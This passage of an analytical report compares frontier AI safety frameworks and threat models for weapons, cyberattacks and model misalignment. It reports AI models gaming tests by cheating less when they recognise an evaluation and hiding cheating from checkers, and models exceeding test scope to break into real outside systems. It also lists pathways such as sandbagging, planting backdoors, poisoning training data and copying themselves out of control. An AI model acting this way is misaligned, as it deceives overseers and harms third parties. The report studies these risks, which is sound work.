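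That last admission means Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 in June if Anthropic had defined the threshold by significant help, as it did for CB-1. CB-2 instead requires a substitute for an expert, so a model can make a capable team significantly more dangerous and stay below it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology requires only that a model "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which may be easier to meet because it assumes an expert is already involved.

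The choice between novice and expert also matters in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Working scientists know more than the attacker in CB-1, but they may lack the money or the novel weapon described in CB-2. A test on undergraduates would miss some of the help a model could give these scientists.

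The verdict on CB-2 had a limited practical effect on Opus 5.5. Anthropic released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and its policy for models over CB-2 is likewise to extend existing protections to a wider set of uses. Under that policy, Anthropic would also do some work on specific threat pathways and share it with policymakers. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model.

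### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

Evaluators of cyber capability have an advantage over their colleagues in biology, in that they can let the model carry out the attack. A simulated company network runs much the same software as a real one, and nobody gets hurt if the model breaks in. OpenAI's two cyber thresholds accordingly describe what a model can do, with no novice and no baseline year. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

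- **The zero-day condition.** Without human intervention, the model can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- **The novel-attack condition.** Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

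The zero-day condition covers one part of the kill chain, while the novel-attack condition covers all of it. Meeting either condition is enough, so a model can be rated Critical for one very dangerous skill even if it could not run a whole attack.

OpenAI at first said only that GPT-6 Astra's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had more evidence by 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working exploits, but it may have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra got its own code to run far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with much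 less output. It also discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

Neither benchmark fully matches the zero-day condition, since both start from flaws that someone else has found. The assessments led by human experts match it more closely. In a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer itself when a web page file was opened. In a hardened operating system, it found several flaws and linked them to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

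This is impressive, but it is a small sample from which to conclude that a model can do the same in "many" critical systems and at "all severity levels", so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It can reasonably argue that browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, so success against them suggests success elsewhere.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, gives a more mixed picture. It reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't reliably reflect how difficult the challenges are for these models. Astra's failure on every Elite challenge still counts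 against a literal reading of "all severity levels". OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating anyway, which seems reasonable because a safety threshold should err towards overstating a model's capability.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. After the August pause in training and a delay to the release, OpenAI decided that its strengthened protections were sufficient and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the stronger protections against harmful cyber actions to the Critical rating. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

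### The whole chain in one test

Direct evidence on the novel-attack condition came on 1 December, in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. In its earlier ranges the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, has none. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives the results:

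| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Long attack chains could explain the jump from none to all, even though Astra was better than Sol by a factor of only about two to four in Irregular's results. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model manages each one 90 per cent of the time, it completes the attack 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a provider that tests single stages may see steady progress while the ability to carry out whole attacks appears suddenly. The institute also reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building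 their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

The institute considers the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating, and specifically for the novel-attack condition, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test conditions bear on each part of that condition:

- **"End-to-end".** A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold, so the test says less about breaking in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.
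- **"Hardened".** The network had automated security controls and no security team watching and responding. Nobody learned whether the models could avoid detection by people.
- **Size and connections.** The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker less to search, but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.
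- **Safeguards.** The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right condition for measuring capability, and the wrong one for predicting what a member of the public could do with the released model.

The head start alone can't explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and it regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. The lack of defenders is therefore not a reason to dismiss the verdict, but a provider whose threat model was an intrusion into a closely watched bank would still need another test.

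The threshold does not mention an attacker, but the cost of each attempt helps show who could carry out the attack. At a median cost of $168, somebody with $10,000 and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could pay for about 60 attempts of this kind. A provider that had considered only well-funded states would have to add many poorer attackers to its threat model.

### Putting numbers on the stages

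All these verdicts require the provider to infer danger from test results, and most rely on judgement to do so. Quantitative risk modelling tries to calculate the danger instead. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one such method in December 2025, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The analyst defines a scenario, splits it into quantities, and estimates each one for a world without AI help. The analyst then picks indicators such as benchmark scores, estimates how a given score would change each quantity, and combines the results into an estimate of harm.

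In a companion paper, SaferAI's researchers applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. They took the attack stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then asked experts to use scores on two cyber benchmarks to estimate how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts.

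A small invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Without AI, 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attack has three stages, with chances of 50, 20 and 40 per cent, so 4 per cent of attempts succeed. Each success does $1 million of damage:

200 × 5 × 0.04 × $1 million = $40 million a year

Experts look at a new model's benchmark scores and estimate that it would double the chance at the middle stage, from 20 to 40 per cent. They also expect it to attract 100 more groups and let each group make eight attempts:

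300 × 8 × 0.08 × $1 million = $192 million a year

The damage rises by a factor of 4.8. Only a factor of two comes from the model making attacks more likely to succeed. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from more attackers and more attempts, which a capability test does not measure. Counting these is a real strength of the method, because a provider that looked only at success rates would underestimate the threat by more than half.

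The output depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If they would accept any increase between 1.1 and 4 times for the middle stage, between 1 and 2 times for the number of groups, and between 1 and 3 times for attempts, the damage could be anywhere from $44 million to $960 million. SaferAI handles such ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity thousands of times and calculates the harm each time. The resulting distribution shows how unlikely the extremes are. But the simulation adds no information about attackers, so if the experts have all read the same reports and share the same mistake, the distribution will reproduce it. The link from a benchmark to a real attack is also a guess, and once models score 100 per cent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the benchmark can no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

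Defenders of the method can reply that a provider that declares a model High or Critical has made the same guesses without writing them down. With numbers, a critic can accept the estimate for the middle stage, reject the one for new attackers, and see how much the answer changes. I find this persuasive for cybercrime, where critics can check at least the figures for a world without AI against insurance and police records. Biological attacks by novices are so rare that experts would have to estimate those figures too. A provider trying to show that it meets a limit as strict as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million per year would be relying on estimates that could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

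## Threats from the model itself, and whether the list of threats is complete

In the threat models for weapons and cybercrime, the harmful intent comes from a person. When the possible attacker is the model itself, its tendencies matter as well as its abilities. For example, a weaker model that quietly corrupts a company's safety research once in a thousand tasks might be a serious threat, while a stronger model that could do so but never would is no threat in that respect.

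Tendencies are harder to test than abilities, because one successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that the model always behaves well. If testers watch 10,000 runs and see no sabotage, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million tasks in real use, the model could still commit sabotage up to 30,000 times. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests.

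### When the model can affect the evidence

An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. As expected, it then cheated more on a set of coding tasks. But when the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The version from before this training showed no such significant change. When the researchers told the trained model that someone would check its work for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating.

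Anthropic deliberately made this model misbehave, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is in released models. It does show that a clean result can mean either that the model is well behaved or that it recognised the test. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, and its tests find nothing. If the tests would expose such a tendency 95 per cent of the time, the provider's estimate should fall to about 0.6 per cent. If the model is good at hiding and the tests would expose the tendency only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent. The provider therefore has to estimate how well the model can hide before deciding how much weight to give a clean result.

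A model can also distort evidence about other models. In simulated workplaces, researchers working with Anthropic found frontier models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. Providers increasingly use models for this kind of work. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. A misaligned model would therefore have chances to affect how its successors are trained and judged.

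### Eight pathways to later harm

The August report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the first, a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so makes serious harm more likely later. The model need not hurt anyone directly. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

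1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general, a form of sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company's control and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
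7. It undermines research at other well-funded AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions within major governments.

These are the eight pathways from the February report, with some rewording, but Anthropic has changed what counts as taking one of them. In February, Anthropic included cases where a model altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and named innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one possible cause. The August threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

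The exclusion fits Anthropic's new definition of misalignment, which thezvi quotes in full. Under this definition, a particular computation that a model performs is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains the model to follow. The computation does not have to be observable. The definition covers a model that schemes and then gives a harmless-looking answer, but not one that wrecks an experiment through carelessness.

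Carelessness calls for code review and better testing, while scheming calls for evidence about what the model is trying to do, so it makes sense to separate them. A threat model that mixed them would also be hard to test. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi cites, pointed out that carelessness can lead to scheming. An AI that is careless when starting other AI agents or training a new model can produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. Neither of the other two threat models in the August report obviously covers this.

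### Splitting the total into parts

Anthropic defines risk here as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It limits the main analysis to Mythos 5 and Model 2 and divides the total into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two parts cover misalignment that emerges naturally, meaning that nobody put it there on purpose. The third covers cases where a person or another AI did, for example by poisoning the training data. Anthropic then divides the listed part again, by kind of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is what the company already has reason to think exists. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so training and testing would probably reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears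 only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic gives ratings in words rather than numbers, and argues for them in a series of numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
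| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm together (Claim 4) | Included in the rating to the left | Low (Claim 5) |

thezvi objects that these equations are accounting identities, true by definition and perhaps not very useful, since nobody can measure most of the terms. That is fair, but writing them out does show what the argument depends on. Anthropic gives no rating for the harm that unknown, pervasive misalignment would do, and is only mildly confident of stopping it. So this row is low only because Anthropic thinks such misalignment very unlikely to exist. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the harm a million deaths and the unstopped share 30 per cent, the expected toll would be 300 deaths. If the chance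 were really 2 per cent, it would be 6,000.

thezvi also doubts the mild confidence about stopping it. Pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already got past training, testing and everyday use, so a company that missed it for so long would probably have trouble stopping it as well.

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, and lists stronger covert capabilities than expected as a limitation. The evidence for Claim 1 is that current models are bad at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, at leaving things out of that written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If models are bad at hiding, a clean test is strong evidence, as in the case above where suspicion fell to 0.6 per cent. However,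 most of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding might do badly on them on purpose.

### Is the list sufficient?

Claim 7 of the report, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has to establish that the second part of the total, the risk through unlisted pathways, is low. It takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, compared with nine for Claim 1 and twelve for Claim 3. The February report covered "other pathways" in about a page at the end of its list, so the August version at least states its assumptions more openly.

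Claim 7 matters more than its length suggests because Anthropic counts misalignment as "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight priority pathways. Claims 3 and 4 are about severe misalignment, so even if both are right, they don't cover a tendency that could cause a catastrophe only by another route. thezvi complains that the definitions treat the chosen examples as the threats that matter, when they are only some of them. Anthropic also relies on Claim 7 when assessing the risk from the listed pathways, where it argues that irreversible harm from models working inside the company would come through pathway 5 or 6.

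Anthropic argues, roughly, that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and listed the routes it found, and that each is either unlikely or likely to be caught. This implies a low risk from routes that are not on the list only if three further things are true.

**Anthropic's search found most of the important routes.** The list has some support. Anthropic has done this kind of risk assessment, with outside reviewers, since its 2025 pilot report, and the eight pathways cover research, code, data, escape and outside institutions. But the people who searched are also the ones who judge that the search was thorough. The list also stayed the same from February to August, while the models became much more capable. That could mean the list was good from the start, or that nobody looked very hard for additions.

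Researchers have found threats to add to the list. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a model that behaves well at release but becomes misaligned during use, after which the misalignment spreads between copies. This becomes more plausible as companies let their AIs keep memories, share context and learn during deployment. Redwood found that the Claude Mythos risk report was the only company report to discuss this risk explicitly for a particular model. The threat concerns how misalignment starts rather than the harm it leads to, so a company with a complete list of harmful outcomes could still miss it by testing the model only as it was at release.

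Anthropic often argues, in thezvi's summary, that because the strongest form of a danger is unlikely, the danger as a whole probably is too. This assumes that any routes Anthropic missed are less dangerous than the ones it found. The argument works when the weaker forms need the same abilities, since a model that cannot corrupt one research project unnoticed probably cannot corrupt twenty, but not when a different form needs less skill or no secrecy. Several of the eight pathways involve patient, deliberate sabotage, and thezvi calls them "cartoonish" compared with what went wrong at OpenAI before the security incident involving Hugging Face. In his account, most of the harm there was incidental to what the models were trying to do, including accidental corruption of the training process.

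The most promising defence of Claim 7 is that **safeguards against the listed routes also work against the others**. Anthropic's monitoring looks for several broad kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task, as well as for the eight pathways, so it could catch a route that is not on the list. Claim 1 also helps, because if models are bad at hiding, they will struggle with any plan that requires secrecy, listed or not. But a plan that does not require secrecy could still go unnoticed if it happens where nobody is monitoring.

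thezvi compares the problem to testing a model on questions it has already seen. Dealing with eight threats shows little about a ninth if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. The comparison also suggests a better test. Anthropic could finalise its safeguards, ask outsiders who have not read the list to invent new threats, and count how many of them the safeguards would stop. If they stopped 18 of 20, that would be better evidence for Claim 7 than another round of thinking about the original eight.

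Two teams working separately could also roughly estimate how many threats are missing from their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team lists eight threats, another lists six, and four are on both lists, the estimate is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 threats. The teams have found ten between them, so about two are missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently, but AI safety researchers read the same papers and have the same worries, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The method also counts threats without measuring how bad they are. Still, if the two lists hardly overlapped, neither could be called sufficient.

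### What happens when the listed risks shrink

Unlisted threats make up a larger share of the remaining risk as a provider gets better at handling the listed ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 100 in a million through listed pathways, 10 in a million through unlisted ones, and 5 in a million from engineered misalignment. The provider then makes two rounds of improvements, each of which cuts the listed risk by 90% and leaves the other two unchanged.

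| | Listed | Unlisted | Engineered | Total | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10 | 5 | 115 | 9% |
| After one round | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 40% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 63% |

The first round removes 90 in a million, the second removes only 9, and a third could remove at most 1. After the second round, a provider that reported only the listed risk would say it had made its model a hundred times safer, although the total risk had fallen by a factor of about seven.

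If some of the safeguards were general, so that each round also halved the unlisted risk, the total after two rounds would be 8.5 and engineered misalignment would be the largest part. So a provider with most of its listed risks under control should probably prefer a general safeguard to a slightly better specific one.

Engineered misalignment deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk low because a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that, in the second reason, Anthropic confuses the intent to tamper with a model with the intent to cause a catastrophe. Someone could tamper with a model for profit or political advantage and cause a catastrophe without meaning to.

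### Automated research: a gap within a threat model

A threat model can also include the right harm but omit some of the ways it could happen. METR found such a gap in Anthropic's second threat model, on automated research. Besides upsetting the balance of power, very fast progress could cause people to lose control if the AI also has dangerous goals. AI research gets special attention because faster progress there could lead to many other risks.

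Anthropic's February rating of very low risk from automated R&D depended on Claude Opus 4.6 being far from able to automate that work fully. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that progress could become dangerously fast even without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

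A simple formula shows the size of the problem. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work 20 times faster, research goes about 4.2 times as fast, although people still do a fifth of it. AI can about double the pace by doing only half the work, if it does that half almost instantly. The human share can also include time spent waiting for computers to finish an experiment. If that waiting takes up half of a project, automating the thinking can at most double the project's speed. So METR's objection shows only that the lack of full automation could not rule out a large acceleration, not that one was near in February.

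METR also thought the evidence on full automation was weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance, so even if all 16 chose it, they could have thought the chance was anywhere from near zero to almost 50 per cent. Five respondents first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of them did not give a direct answer when contacted, and in its original review METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

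METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, relying largely on evidence from outside the report. This evidence included its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion could well be right despite the inadequate argument for it, but the next model would not have months of public use to make up for a weak argument.

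Anthropic's August report deals with partial automation more directly. It describes the worst version of the threat as AI research that speeds itself up until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. Anthropic's threshold is far lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress due to automation, which it treats as a possible early warning. Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its research but had not doubled the pace. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on an internal test of whether models could find the causes of past research problems. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

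In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and written with access to much more internal data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July, the date up to which the report assesses them. Anthropic planned to have certain protections ready by the time its models reached that threshold, including very ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development. If the models had crossed it by 15 July, those protections were due by then.

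The August evidence on other technologies remained thin. Anthropic looked at robotics, biotechnology, energy and several other fields, but its figure for robotics, a 10 per cent speed-up, was one interviewee's estimate.

### The incidents disclosed in July

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left it connected. The models' cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

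Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed another set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

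On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a test the institute ran. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

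Nine in 43 is about one in five, and three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. The rates are not directly comparable, because the institute counted any unsanctioned action with real effects, while Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to outside systems. But a difference this large is a reason not to quote a single rate for how often a model misbehaves, since the rate depends heavily on the setting.

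None of the eight pathways describes these events well. The models attacked outsiders while trying to complete a task. They were not sabotaging research, escaping, or undermining a government. Anthropic's priority threat models do not include cyberattacks, which it handles mainly as misuse by people, and the misalignment threat model is about tampering inside the organisation that uses the model. Neither category fits a model that attacks a stranger's computer without anyone asking it to.

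Anthropic could fairly reply that Claim 7 concerns catastrophic harm and that these incidents were nowhere near catastrophic. A false belief that the target was simulated also explains some of the behaviour in the first group. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so in the August report's terms they were known misalignment, which Anthropic rates as likely to exist and low in expected harm. Anthropic knew about these problems but had not foreseen what they would lead to, so better tests of the models' character alone would not have filled the gap.

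The incidents also count against part of the argument that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model in time. Under Claim 5, a model that wanted to do serious damage would probably have to try many times, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt has a chance *d* of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of being caught, 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If all 50 happen in a place that nobody searches, the chance is zero. Anthropic's first search failed in this way because it missed a whole group of transcripts. The models lacked covert abilities and had left plenty of evidence in their transcripts, but that did not help until someone looked. The later search of 481 million transcripts is evidence that nothing similar had happened elsewhere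 in those records, but it came after the fact, and a safeguard has to work sooner.

### From "very low" to "low"

In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept its February risk rating of very low but said the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards. In August it raised the rating to low. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

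Anthropic also wrote in August that its detailed arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". That seems inconsistent with its own total, which includes engineered misalignment, a risk it rates as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. But Anthropic attaches no numbers to these ratings, so it may not mean them so exactly. The company's change from "very low" to "low" would be a tenfold increase if the ratings mean one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but only a doubling if they mean one in 1,000 and one in 500.

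There is still a good case for rating the risk higher than the arguments suggest, because the arguments may be wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, such as a missing pathway, and that the true risk would then be 5 per cent. The overall chance is

(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

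or about 6 in 10,000. Most of this comes from the possibility of a mistake, so more work on the original analysis would hardly reduce it. thezvi makes a similar point when he writes that even someone who accepted all the claims should still call the risk low rather than very low. His own inclination is to call it medium.

Outside review can make some mistakes less likely, depending on what the reviewers see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can check the company's argument, but they are less likely to find a threat that nobody at the company wrote down.

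The list of reported limitations has a similar gap. Anthropic gives four: models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. All four concern how well Anthropic understands its models, and Anthropic does not include the possibility that its list of pathways is incomplete. The higher rating allows for that possibility only in a general way. Adding a ninth pathway for unprompted attacks on outsiders would be more useful, because Anthropic would then have to estimate how often models do this, say which safeguards would stop them, and report in the next document whether those safeguards had worked.

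## How threat models differ between providers

Other providers focus on different dangers from those in Anthropic's eight pathways, describe them in different terms, and have changed their views considerably in 2026. All seven companies compared here are on METR's December 2025 list, and five have since replaced the versions it includes.

The newer documents are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (now version 3.4), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's framework (2026), and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI has a legal document with the same title as Microsoft's, which it uses alongside its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Amazon's framework also dates from 2025. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the baseline is what a provider compares the model's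 help with.

| Provider and date | Domains | Actor | Baseline | Form of threshold | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Science graduates, well-funded expert teams, the model itself | AI models of 2023 for novel weapons, none stated for known ones | Capability, and how people use the model | Has its own threshold, based on access and capacity for subterfuge |
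| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 and 28 May 2026 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement; the 2026 document adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Novices and experts in biology, nobody specific in cyber | Tools of 2021 for novices in biology, 2024 for research speed | Capability | Research Categories in 2025, exploratory tiers in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | People with low to medium resources for CBRN | A world without generative AI | Capability, often tied to expected harm | A lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness |
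| Meta, 8 April 2026 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, loss of control | People of low to high skill, including states, and the model itself | A world without frontier AI | Outcome, converted into a level of risk | Failures of testing or monitoring |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious actors, from amateurs to state hackers | None stated | Acceptable level of risk, with no figures | Tests for tendencies such as deception |
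| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN, cyber, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Low-skilled people up to experts | Tools available now, including downloadable models | Capability, in four levels | Lists loss of control but sets no threshold |
| Amazon, 2025 | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | Non-experts, moderately skilled hackers | Other public research and tools | Capability, one level per domain | None |

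Providers use the label "critical" for different levels of risk. OpenAI's "Critical" is the higher of its two levels, and development stops when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind and Amazon use "critical" for the level at which serious safeguards begin, which is closer to OpenAI's "High". Meta calls a model critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and nothing would reduce the risk. So a model could be rated critical at one company when an equally dangerous model at another would not be.

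OpenAI has two definitions of severe harm. In its document for regulators, it includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

China's best-known framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from July 2025, uses red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warnings. The laboratory then tested models from several developers in seven areas: cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AIs. It found that no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and for most models the laboratory could not rule out that they also crossed the yellow line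 for biology and chemistry. Those models are well behind today's, but the list of areas is broader than any of the seven companies' lists. It includes self-replication, which OpenAI leaves off its list of tracked risks. A long list is easier to adopt for an institute that mostly tests other developers' models, because it seldom has to hold back a product of its own.

### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

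Six of the seven companies name cyberattacks as a danger to assess before release. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so a model could become very good at hacking into power stations without crossing any of them.

Anthropic's main policy does not commit in advance to stated protections once a model reaches a stated level of hacking ability, though Anthropic does put cyber safeguards on its models and watches for hackers among its users. It probably also has duties under California's law, since OpenAI wrote its own legal document partly for that law and included cyber offence.

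OpenAI had such a commitment in August, when it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed this the day after OpenAI reached the conclusion, which it based on tests only a few days old. OpenAI had to improvise some of the safeguards, but it had settled in 2025 that very strong hacking ability was a severe risk, so it did not have to debate that first.

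There are reasonable arguments for leaving out cyber risks. No known cyberattack has come close to what Anthropic means by "catastrophic", and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Google DeepMind similarly recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights of a model that reaches the company's cyber level, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole them.

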